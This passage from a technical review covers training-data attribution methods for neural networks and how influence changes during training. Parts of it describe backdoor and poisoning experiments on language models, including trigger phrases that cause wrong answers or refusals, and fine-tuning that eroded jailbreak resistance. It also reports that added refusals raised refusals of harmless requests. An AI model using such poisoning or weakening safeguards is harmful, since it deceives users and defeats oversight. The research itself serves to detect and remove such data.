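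To separate the two, they used a regularised logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where they could compute the effects accurately. Changing only the training process, from a single gradient step to full re-optimisation near the optimum, produced almost uncorrelated rankings of the training examples. Replacing the query's loss with the raw score of the correct class also changed the ranking considerably. With the specification fixed, the approximate scores were accurate for small changes and became less accurate as the changes grew.

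The choice of behaviour also mattered in practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on science questions that included some poisoned examples. In certain contexts, a trigger phrase made the model give a chosen wrong answer 80.9% of the time. They scored the training data with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several saved checkpoints, and measured how well the scores separated poisoned examples from the rest (1 is perfect, and random scores got 0.105). TracIn reached 0.481 when the behaviour was the loss on the whole response, and 0.872 when it was the model's score for the wrong answer's token. Removing the tenth of examples ranked highest by the token-based method and retraining cut the trigger's success rate to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

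No single behaviour was best in every case. When the planted fault was a mismatched explanation rather than a wrong answer, losses on the explanation worked better. The study did not include the BIF, but the lesson is easy to apply to it because the BIF accepts any observable. A user can record both the score and the loss of the answer token at every draw without further sampling.

Under this framework, another possible reason for the BIF's low LDS on Pythia-14M is that each retrained model took only eight optimiser steps, while the BIF describes a distribution that has fully settled after the change. This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because EK-FAC also assumes re-optimisation and scored highest.

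### Perturbed fine-tuned copies

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates covariances between losses without a Langevin sampler, using copies of the trained model that are each fine-tuned on a slightly different objective. For each copy, it draws a random subset of the training data and a random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example in the subset. The copy trains on the losses of these examples, with a multiple of each example's original gradient, set by $\xi_i$, subtracted. The score for a training example and a query is either the correlation of their losses across the copies or the covariance, as in the BIF but without the minus sign.

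Near a minimum, and ignoring the subsampling, the weights of a copy move by

$$\Delta w\approx \bar H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i(2\xi_i-1)\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*).$$

Let $F$ be the average outer product of the example gradients, which measures how much the gradients vary between examples. The covariance of the weights across copies is then $\bar H^{-1}F\bar H^{-1}/3n$. Pan and colleagues write it as $\bar H^{-1}/n$, which would make the scores classical influence functions. Their proof gives the random factors a variance of 1 instead of 1/3, but this error does not affect rankings. The proof also sets $F$ equal to $\bar H$, which is reasonable when the model's probabilities match the data. Otherwise the copies are distributed like estimates from freshly collected data, not like a posterior. In the earlier example with targets 0, 1 and 5, those two distributions had variances of 1.56 and 0.33. With one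 weight the difference only rescales the scores, but with many weights it can reorder them.

On CIFAR-10, the method used 200 copies of the model, each trained for one pass over 30% of the images. Counting a gradient as three forward passes, this takes about 380 forward passes over the dataset, close to the roughly 425 for the BIF's 400 draws in Kreer and colleagues' experiment. Tuning the learning rate adds to the 380. For two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Pan and colleagues trained 100 copies for 30 steps each, training small added matrices instead of all the weights. Scoring then takes 100 forward passes per example, compared with thousands for a typical BIF run.

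The CIFAR-10 scores were tested by retraining on 2,000 random halves of the data. The LDS was 0.130 with correlations and 0.124 with covariances, better than single-model versions of two gradient-projection methods, TRAK and LoGra, and about equal to EK-FAC. The fitted curve of LDS against the number of copies is nearly flat after 50, so more copies would probably help little. On the language models, removing the method's top-ranked training examples usually hurt test accuracy more than removing LoGra's. The method was not compared with EK-FAC on these models, although that comparison is the most relevant to the BIF.

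The method also works without access to the weights. Pan and colleagues used OpenAI's public API to fine-tune models on 5,000 questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a fixed refusal as the answer. They then fine-tuned 50 copies, each on a random set of 512 examples. In the cases they show where a query triggered the refusal, the top-ranked training examples included poisoned ones. A text search for the trigger word would have found the same examples, so the result is better evidence that the method is feasible than that it is accurate.

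### Information lost at the query

A score can also measure how much an example reduces uncertainty about a prediction. In Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, the score of a group of examples is the increase in the entropy of the model's output on a query when the group is missing. The distribution is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which they build from the gradients of the trained network's outputs. It needs no sampling because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance. If $v$ is the variance of the output with all the data and $v_{-S}$ the variance without the group $S$, the score is

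$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{v_{-S}}{v}.$$

In the one-weight model with targets 0, 1 and 5 and a flat prior, removing any single example raises the variance from $1/3$ to $1/2$, which gives a score of 0.20. The 5 gets the same score as the 0 and the 1, although removing it changes the prediction most. The score does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones, or helpful examples from harmful ones. Removing two examples gives a score of 0.55, more than twice 0.20, because when only one is removed, the others partly compensate for it. Influence functions and the BIF add up the scores of the examples in a group, so they do not capture this redundancy.

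Computing the variance with a group left out requires almost the entire dataset, so Tailor and colleagues also derive a score that takes less compute, the information that the group would supply on its own. The two scores agree to leading order when the data are noisy. The second score requires one pass over the training set to store shortened gradients, which takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, and then a search for each query. They tune the assumed noise level on held-out data.

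Tailor and colleagues planted a small pattern in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images wrong labels, and searched for the 50 planted images behind each misclassified query. Their full score found all of them, and a version that takes less compute found 97.4%. EK-FAC found 5.8% and TRAK 0.9%. Comparing the network's last-layer features, a much simpler method, found 98.5%, so the task hardly requires a Bayesian approach. Their scores did better than feature similarity in another test, where they removed top-ranked images of the same class as a query, retrained, and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. In that test, TRAK came close to their scores on CIFAR-10, and EK-FAC did best for small removals on a language task.

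### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

Any method that samples models near the trained one needs a justification for assuming that its samples resemble the results of training. The usual justification for the BIF is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on noisy minibatch gradients, approximates Bayesian sampling. Two other studies rely on a similar idea without testing it. Nguyen and colleagues treat ensembles and late checkpoints as posterior samples, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume a Boltzmann distribution.

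Mandt, Hoffman and Blei made the case in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). With a constant learning rate, SGD never settles at a minimum. It keeps moving around it, and if the loss is nearly quadratic and the gradient noise is roughly constant, the weights follow a normal distribution. Choosing the learning rate well brings this distribution as close as possible to the posterior. How close depends on the noise. Take a direction with curvature $h$ of the average loss, gradient variance $f$ between examples, learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $m$. For small steps,

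$$V_{\text{SGD}}\approx\frac{\eta f}{2mh},\qquad V_{\text{posterior}}=\frac{1}{nh}.$$

The two match in every direction only if $f$ is the same in every direction. When the model's probabilities match the data, $f$ is roughly equal to $h$, and SGD spreads the weights equally in all directions. The weights then vary as much along a direction with curvature 100 as along one with curvature 1, although the posterior variance along the first is a hundred times smaller. Rescaling the gradients can correct this in principle, but ordinary training lowers the learning rate towards zero, so the weights never reach a stationary distribution.

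Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021) studied functions instead of weights in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. They trained many networks on the same data and found that how often each set of test predictions came up correlated strongly with its estimated posterior probability. They concluded that the posterior mostly determines which function training finds, and that the optimiser matters less. This is the best evidence for the Bayesian view, but it comes from modest image tasks. It also concerns networks trained from random starting weights, so it does not directly support sampling around one checkpoint.

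Other experiments give mixed evidence on how well the posterior matches SGD training. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that image and text classifiers sampled from the ordinary posterior predicted worse than networks trained with SGD, and that artificially sharpening the posterior helped. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a far more exact sampler, found little need for sharpening, and traced much of the earlier effect to data augmentation. In their comparison, ensembles of separately trained networks were about as close to the posterior as samples from SGLD, the BIF's sampler. But averaging over the posterior gave better predictions than standard training, so a single SGD run is not equivalent to the posterior average.

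### What failure would mean for the BIF

If SGD does not approximate Bayesian sampling, the BIF still gives the exact response of the local posterior. At a minimum with ordinary curvature, its leading term agrees with the damped classical formula, whose derivation involves no noise. The average weights of a model trained with SGD also follow the minimum when it moves, at a rate that depends on the inverse Hessian. Using the Langevin sampler is therefore safer than taking covariances over SGD's late checkpoints, which reduce to gradient similarity when SGD spreads the weights equally in all directions.

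If no effective sample count makes the local posterior match the distribution of models that SGD produces, the BIF would lose its main reason for being more accurate than the classical formula. Its extra terms depend on the shape of the local posterior, and in flat directions the localisation strength and the effective sample count determine that shape, not how the network trained. The effective sample count would then be a tuning parameter like damping, and only retraining could show which value works. The wide search on Pythia-14M was tuning of this kind.

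Even if training were perfectly Bayesian, a BIF would miss part of an example's influence, because the local posterior covers only one region of weights. When the full posterior has several separate regions, the total covariance is the average covariance within regions plus the covariance, across regions, of their average losses. The second term describes how extra weight on an example makes training more likely to end in one region than another. A BIF computed around one checkpoint omits this term, and Nguyen and colleagues found that starting weights, which help determine the region, were the largest source of variation. Averaging BIFs sampled around several independently trained models would improve the estimate of the first term but still miss the second.

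One could tell these problems apart by starting from the checkpoint, raising the weight of a group of examples, and running the Langevin sampler until the losses settle, then repeating the experiment with ordinary SGD. If the BIF predicted the sampler's result but not SGD's, the error would come from treating SGD as Bayesian. If it predicted neither, the error would come from the sampling or the linear extrapolation.

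## How influence changes during training

An attribution score usually describes a finished model, but a training example can help a model at one point in training and hinder it at another. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a network learning to recognise dogs, where the examples that teach it what a dog is may later make it harder to tell a poodle from a terrier. They propose stagewise attribution, which measures influence at many checkpoints to track how it rises, falls and changes sign.

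The BIF suits the study of how influence changes during training because it does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss. One can start the sampler from each saved checkpoint and compute the same covariances. EK-FAC would need a new fit for each checkpoint. Lee and colleagues chose the BIF because they wanted to cover many checkpoints with a small set of examples.

Lee and colleagues define influence at an early checkpoint even for examples the optimiser has not yet reached. Such an example has a count of 0 in the posterior instead of 1. The derivative with respect to the count still exists, and it measures the effect of introducing the example rather than reweighting it.

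An influence score computed at step 5,000 measures how the query's loss at that step responds to a change in a training example's weight, not how seeing the example at that step affects the finished model.

### Two phases

Lee and colleagues predict how influence changes using singular learning theory, which holds that singular models can learn in stages. The posterior concentrates for a while in one region of weights, around one kind of solution, and then moves to another. Lee and colleagues call these regions phases.

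Suppose the posterior has a share $\pi$ of its probability in phase $U$ and the rest in phase $V$. Let $C_U$ be the covariance of the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ within $U$, let $m_i^U$ be the average loss on $i$ there, and define the same quantities for $V$. The average of the product of the two losses is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\ell_j]=\pi\,(C_U+m_i^Um_j^U)+(1-\pi)\,(C_V+m_i^Vm_j^V).$$

Subtracting the product of the overall averages, $\pi m_i^U+(1-\pi)m_i^V$ and $\pi m_j^U+(1-\pi)m_j^V$, leaves

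$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\pi C_U+(1-\pi)C_V+\pi(1-\pi)\,(m_i^U-m_i^V)(m_j^U-m_j^V).$$

This is the law of total covariance for two phases. The terms with $C_U$ and $C_V$ together give the average covariance within the phases. The last term comes from the difference between the phases. It is zero when one phase has all the probability and largest when the probability is split evenly between them.

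For example, suppose the covariance within each phase is $-0.05$. The average loss on $i$ is 2.0 in $U$ and 1.0 in $V$, and the average loss on $j$ is 3.0 in $U$ and 2.5 in $V$. The differences between phases are 1.0 and 0.5, so the last term is $0.5\,\pi(1-\pi)$.

| Share of $U$ | Within phases | Between phases | Total covariance | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
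| 90% | −0.05 | 0.045 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 50% | −0.05 | 0.125 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.045 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0% | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Within either phase, extra weight on $i$ slightly raises the loss on $j$. During the transition, the extra weight also moves probability towards $V$, where both losses are lower, and this effect is stronger. The BIF therefore changes sign once the smaller phase has more than about 11% of the probability, and changes back at the end of the transition. Lee and colleagues predict that such peaks will be largest for the examples on which the two phases disagree most.

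The theory also gives the number of examples at which the posterior switches from $U$ to $V$. With $n$ examples, the log odds of $V$ against $U$ are roughly $n\,\Delta L-\Delta\lambda\ln n$. Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the average loss is in $V$, and $\Delta\lambda$ is how much higher the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, is in $V$. The posterior favours the simpler solution $U$ until there are enough examples for the lower loss of $V$ to outweigh its complexity. If $\Delta L=0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda=10$, the odds are even at about 9,100 examples. The share of $V$ rises from 10% to 90% between about 8,900 and 9,400 examples, so a user with widely spaced checkpoints could miss the peak.

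### A network that learns a hierarchy

Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on a problem that Andrew Saxe and colleagues had solved mathematically. A two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine. The features form a tree that divides living things into animals and plants, animals into mammals and birds, and mammals into dogs and cats. The network has 15 outputs, which fits a tree with one feature for every group and every item. In such a tree, the levels from top to bottom appear in the data with strengths of about 3.9, 2.6, 1.7 and 1. Stronger patterns take fewer steps to learn, so a network that starts from very small weights learns the broadest distinctions first.

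The researchers measured the influence of the dog on the other items throughout 10,000 passes over the data, in three ways:

- They ran the sampler from successive checkpoints and computed the BIF.
- They derived a formula from the known solution. It works out how a change in the dog's weight alters the patterns in the data, and from that how the network's outputs differ at each moment.
- They retrained the network without the dog and subtracted its loss on each item from the original network's loss at the same moment.

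The curves had similar shapes. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow and raised the loss on the pine. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog's influence on the sparrow became harmful. This is because a network that has learned only to recognise animals in general gives them all the same averaged features, and more weight on the dog shifts that average towards mammals. The dog helped with the cat for longer. It helped most at about step 3,000 and did the most harm at about step 6,000, when the network was learning to tell the two apart. The peaks occurred when the network's internal representations of the items split.

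The formula multiplies everything by the remaining error on the query. The finished network can fit all eight items, so this error and the influence both shrink towards zero. Applying the formula only at the end of training would reveal almost no influence, even though the dog item had both helped and harmed learning of the other animals earlier.

The agreement is partly due to selection, because Lee and colleagues tried a range of sampler settings and showed the BIF curve that correlated best with retraining. The correlation varied smoothly across these settings and was generally highest with small steps and strong localisation, where the BIF approaches gradient similarity. The classical influence function showed the same trends when given enough damping. The experiment supports the claim that influence changes in stages, but it does not show that the BIF measures those changes better than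 older methods.

### Removing an example for a short time

If an example's influence peaks at some point in training, removing it then should have the largest effect. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for 100 epochs at a time, starting a new window every 200 epochs, and added up the resulting difference in another item's loss over each window.

For the cat, removal did the most damage at about epoch 3,000 and helped most at about epoch 6,000, as the influence curve had predicted. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier, because the sparrow shares only the broader category of animal with the dog.

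The test measures the loss only while the dog is missing. It shows that the network's response to the dog depends on timing, but not that the effect of a brief removal would last until the end of training. In this network the effect may well fade, since later training can still fit all eight items.

### Token classes in Pythia

For language models, Lee and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They sorted tokens into six classes: parts of words, word ends, formatting, left delimiters such as opening brackets, right delimiters, and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if it followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. A token can belong to several classes or to none. They averaged the normalised BIF over all pairs of tokens from two classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

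The influence between induction tokens began to strengthen at about step 128, kept strengthening for roughly 30,000 steps and then weakened. According to Lee and colleagues, this matches earlier work by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found that Pythia models start to learn the induction circuit at about step 128 and that the circuit is strongest near step 30,000.

Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training, but their influence soon became harmful, and increasingly so as the model learned to distinguish them. An analysis by delimiter type found that opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets came to help others of the same type later in training, but round brackets did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pairing of the signs may explain this.

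Each run used only 600 sequences of 55 tokens and four chains of 200 draws, with no burn-in. Under the plain update, chains with these settings would reach only 10% to 18% of their final variance in flat directions, although the preconditioned sampler changes the step sizes. The shared rise in loss at the start of the chains lowers every BIF, so differences between classes are more reliable than the sign of any one average. Lee and colleagues report that the overall pattern varied little across the four combinations of settings they tried. They chose the plotted settings by how well a token's 30 most influential neighbours predicted its class, which favours settings where influence depends on class.

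Another experiment gives cleaner evidence. The public checkpoints are sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on artificial sequences whose second half repeats a random first half. No two sequences had any tokens in common, so shared tokens could not produce a correlation. The BIF between the repeated halves of different sequences strengthened suddenly, peaked and then settled, whereas the BIF between the random halves did not change. The attention heads' induction score, which measures how strongly a head carries out the repetition rule, began to rise just before the BIF changed, so the BIF detected the circuit as it formed but did not predict it.

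### Changing the data at a chosen time

Lee and colleagues then tested whether they could use the curve to decide when to intervene. They trained copies of a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps, multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window that began at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. A control model had no upweighting. All the models had the same starting weights and data order.

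In the control model, induction heads formed at about step 7,000, and the induction score peaked at about step 9,000. The BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then faster. Upweighting during the earliest windows delayed the induction circuit or prevented it from forming properly. Upweighting from step 2,000 had little effect on when it formed. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the induction score rose sharply during the intervention, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

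The same tokens had opposite effects at different times, but this does not establish the BIF as the best guide to timing. The BIF fell over the period in which later windows worked better, so its predictions are hard to distinguish from the simpler rule that upweighting works best shortly before a circuit would form anyway. The published comparison also shows one model per window, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with different starting weights.

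A related experiment in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) complicates the finding about early upweighting. The paper used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in a small model of the same size, then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 2 or 4 from the start of training, with four models trained for each setting. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made the circuit form sooner, and models with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

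If early upweighting did lasting harm, one might expect it to delay the circuit in these models too. But Wang and Murfet also upweighted their tokens during the later, receptive period, which may have outweighed the early harm. The two groups also chose their tokens differently. Running the timed windows with Wang and Murfet's tokens would help separate these explanations. Wang and Murfet did not test timing, but they plan to adjust the data during training in future work.

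The right window also depends on the model, so a schedule from one training run may not suit another. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the induction circuit in another small language model formed over two stages of training, ending at steps 9,000 and 17,500.

### Adding up effects along the training path

TracIn and SOURCE also look beyond the final checkpoint, but they combine what they find into a single score. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define an example's influence as the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used the example. With one example per step, these influences add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole of training. In practice, TracIn approximates this from saved checkpoints $w_1,\dots,w_k$ with learning rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$:

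$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i,j)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\,\nabla\ell_i(w_c)^\top\nabla\ell_j(w_c).$$

Here positive scores mark helpful examples. The choice of checkpoints matters. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, they found more deer and frogs near the top of the list at the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks at the 150th. In a test on handwritten digits, checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly gave better scores than the same number of evenly spaced ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that using only selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy.

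TracIn scores an example only by the change it causes at each step. Unrolled differentiation also accounts for how later training alters that change. If an example shifts the weights at one step, every later step multiplies the shift by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian of that step's batch. In the one-weight model with output $w$, $H$ is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, less than 1% of the shift remains after 50 steps.

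Tracking every step requires storing the whole training run. SOURCE, from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids this by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, and a direction of curvature $\sigma$, it multiplies the example's gradient by

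$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

and then multiplies the result by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ for each later segment, using that segment's own values. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, a later segment erases almost all of an earlier effect in a direction of curvature 1 but keeps 90% of it in a direction of curvature 0.01. An example from early in training therefore affects the final model mainly through flat directions.

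With a single segment, the formula is close to a damped influence function with damping $1/\eta K$. The length of training therefore sets the damping, so the user does not have to choose it.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This took about six times as much computation as an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. With one trained model per method, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions on a range of regression, image and text tasks. When they averaged scores over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, the combination on which Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF.

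The advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. When Bae and colleagues stopped training after three epochs on partly corrupted data, influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another test, they trained a network on images from several domains, such as digits rotated by different angles, and then on images from one more domain. SOURCE could trace the final behaviour to the first stage alone, but influence functions had to treat both stages as one dataset. Lee and colleagues did not compare the BIF with TracIn or SOURCE.

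Lee and colleagues object that opposite effects can cancel in methods that sum influence over training. If an example lowers a query's loss by 0.3 in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in a later one, its total influence is zero, although it mattered in both stages. They accept that the total may still correctly describe how the example affected the final model. The problem is also partly in how results are reported, because TracIn and SOURCE compute a separate term for each checkpoint or segment before adding them up, and a user can inspect those terms. In SOURCE, however, the terms describe effects on the final model, whereas the BIF at a checkpoint describes the model at that point in training.

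In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) ask how the final model would differ if one example had been missing from one training step. They point out that classical influence functions give two copies of the same example the same score, no matter when they appeared in training. The BIF at a single checkpoint has this limitation too, because both copies have the same loss at every draw.

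One study estimated the influence of training data by unrolling and found three periods in Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing training batches carefully only in the two periods of high influence, which covered less than half of training, improved the model about as much as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first period, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement. These averages cover all the data, so they could hide a different trend for a pattern such as induction, whose tokens might matter most in the middle of training.

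### The gap between the theory and SGD

Lee and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learning and the path SGD takes as the main theoretical gap in their work. In the theory, stages arise because the posterior moves to a more complex solution as the number of examples grows. In the toy experiment, the network saw the same eight items throughout, so the number of examples never changed. Its stages came from the small starting weights, near which gradients are tiny and the strongest patterns grow first.

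The two-phase argument also concerns the full posterior, whereas the experiments measured local ones. With the plotted settings for the toy network, localisation lets a weight vary by only about 0.014 in a flat direction. Learning even the weakest level of the tree moves the weights by more than 1 along a single direction. The draws therefore probably stayed within one phase, in which case the between-phase term cannot have caused the peaks. A simpler explanation is that while the network is learning a new distinction, the examples involved have large gradients in a shared direction, so their losses move together. That would also explain why the damped classical formula showed the same pattern.

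Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, but they provide some evidence for it. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. A simpler rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, also fitted the training data. Separately trained models learned one rule or the other. When both rules fit the data, the posterior should favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's.

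Adding strings that were almost correctly nested raised the coefficient of the nesting rule, as intended, and all 100 models retrained on this data learned the counting rule. A second set of added strings, meant to make the counting rule more complex, instead lowered the coefficients of both rules, especially the nesting rule's, and more models then learned to nest. Average accuracy on strings where the two rules disagree was 0.31 with the original data, 0.004 with the first set added and 0.497 with the second.

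In both cases, SGD moved towards the rule whose relative complexity had fallen, as the theory predicts, although one intervention did not work as intended. The experiment comes closer than the stagewise BIF to testing the between-phase term because it changes which solution training finds. However, it required trained models of both kinds, and someone studying a single language model has only the solution that training reached.

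## Tracing learned dispositions to training data

In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, models learned one of two rules that fitted the training data equally well and disagreed only on new strings. In *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that such cases are central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Two networks can do equally well in training yet compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Ordinary testing may miss the difference, so they argue that alignment requires understanding how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure generalises. Kreer and colleagues place the BIF within this research programme. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet co-wrote the position paper. Hoogland also led the BIF project, and Murfet also co-developed patterning,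 a method for choosing training data.

A disposition is a tendency that a model shows over many inputs, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting that it doesn't know something. To trace a disposition to training data, a researcher must choose an observable that represents it and score the training examples that might have produced it. The researcher must then change the data based on the scores, retrain, and check whether the disposition changes as predicted. Few experiments include all of these steps, and some of the most informative ones used attribution methods other than Bayesian influence functions.

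### An observable for a tendency

The loss on one answer is a poor measure of a disposition because it also depends on the topic and the wording. The average loss over many answers is a better measure. Suppose the losses on different answers share a component that varies across draws with variance 1, and each answer adds an independent component with variance 9. The loss on one answer then has a correlation of 0.32 with the shared component, while the average over 300 answers has a correlation of 0.99.

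The shared component may still reflect something other than the disposition. If all 300 answers are refusals that open with "I cannot", the average also measures how readily the model produces that phrase. Subtracting the loss on a matched answer without the disposition removes some of this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues did this subtraction with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

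The BIF allows a more direct measure because it needs only the observable's value at each draw, whereas the classical formula needs its gradient and therefore an observable that is a smooth function of the weights. A researcher could have every sampled model answer 300 questions and count how many it declines. With 2,000 draws, this would take 600,000 answers, and the count would be uninformative if the sampled models rarely changed their answers. Kreer and colleagues used only losses as observables.

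### An assistant's statement of its goals

Kreer and colleagues tried only one query about a disposition, an assistant's answer about its objective function, and neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found clearly related training text. One obstacle was the small pool of 400 sequences. Another was that the query came from Grosse and colleagues' study of assistant models, while Pythia-2.8B is a plain text predictor not trained as an assistant. The answer therefore didn't express a tendency of the model under study, and its loss measured only how improbable another system's text was under Pythia. The failure is weak evidence about whether the BIF can trace a disposition that a model has.

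### Abstention and refusal

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied a disposition that their models did acquire in training, which was to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. Their observable was the average log-likelihood of short abstaining answers to 300 held-out questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

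They scored the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, not with the BIF. From each end of the ranking they took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data. They called an example helpful if the scores predicted that more weight on it would strengthen abstention, and harmful if the scores predicted the opposite. They then retrained each model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, after one of these changes to the chosen examples:

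- deleting them
- doubling their weight in the loss
- keeping the instructions but replacing the responses with abstaining ones
- keeping the instructions but replacing the responses with statements of willingness to comply

Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Varying the upweighting strength or the number of examples produced no consistent pattern either. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reweighting influential examples worked little better than reweighting random ones.

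Luo and colleagues got much better results by rewriting the responses to encourage abstention. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
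| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Any 1,600 abstaining responses might teach a model to abstain more, so the random column is the right comparison. Choosing examples by influence added 4 to 16 percentage points in seven of the eight cases and 2 points in the eighth, Gemma's harmful examples. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 610 unanswerable questions, where chance alone moves a result by about 2 points.

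The models also declined more of the answerable questions. OLMo2-7B's abstentions were correct 77% of the time with the original data, 68% after the harmful examples were rewritten, and 73% after random rewriting.

Inaccurate scores don't easily explain the failure of reweighting, because scores can be quite inaccurate and still beat a random choice. Suppose the true effects of the 64,000 examples on the observable are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. The total effect of 1,600 random examples would typically be about $40s$, while the 1,600 with the largest true effects would total about $3{,}740s$. Even if the scores correlated with the true effects at only 0.1, the 1,600 top-scoring examples would total about $374s$, nine times the typical random total.

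EK-FAC's scores may have had almost no relation to the effects of retraining. Alternatively, even the best 1,600 examples may have too small an effect to detect with 610 questions, perhaps because the other 62,400 compensate. Timing could also contribute, since an example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another, and Luo and colleagues changed an example's weight for the whole run.

Rewriting an example removes the old response and adds a new one, so for small changes the predicted effect is the new response's influence minus the old one's. Rewriting a harmful example replaces a response that discourages abstention with one that encourages it, which would explain why this worked best in three of the four models. But deleting the harmful examples had little effect, so most of the benefit of rewriting probably came from the new responses.

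The choice of examples still mattered because it determined which questions the new responses answered. Many of the selected instructions concerned things nobody could know. One harmful example included a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the original response confidently compared them. The model learns more from an abstaining response to an instruction like that than from one to a routine request.

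Two other results also suggest that the scores found examples that bear on abstention without reliably showing whether each one makes it more or less likely. On OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the absolute size of their influence worked about as well as ranking them by signed influence, and both did better than TRAK, gradient similarity and several simpler rules. The sign also varied between models. Of Gemma's 1,600 most harmful examples, 12.5% to 15.2% were among the most helpful for each of the other models, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

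The rewriting results therefore don't confirm that the selected examples caused the disposition. An influence score predicts the effect of reweighting, and reweighting did not have the predicted effect. By contrast, when Li and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data in their poisoning experiment, the planted trigger almost stopped working. A planted trigger depends on a few similar examples, whereas a tendency to abstain probably depends on much of the data.

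Luo and colleagues used the BIF only as a check, not to choose examples, so their results don't show how well it would choose them. At several checkpoints they sampled the local posterior and correlated the loss on the 300 abstaining answers with the loss on each selected example, once with its original response and once with the abstaining one. The abstaining responses correlated more strongly throughout fine-tuning. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same draws, but the result is not surprising. The 300 target answers are short sentences such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer", and the new responses came from a pool of similar sentences. Their losses would probably move together even if training on one had no effect on the model's behaviour on the other.

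On OLMo2-7B, the same procedure changed how often the model refused harmful requests. In one jailbreak benchmark, the model resisted 79% of harmful prompts with the original data, 88% after helpful examples were rewritten with refusals, and 33% after they were rewritten with statements of compliance. Rewriting random examples with statements of compliance lowered the figure to 35%, so the choice of examples hardly mattered on this benchmark. The choice mattered more on another benchmark, where rewriting helpful examples this way lowered the score from 84% to 42%, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 63%. The added refusals also lowered the model's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 52% to 25%.

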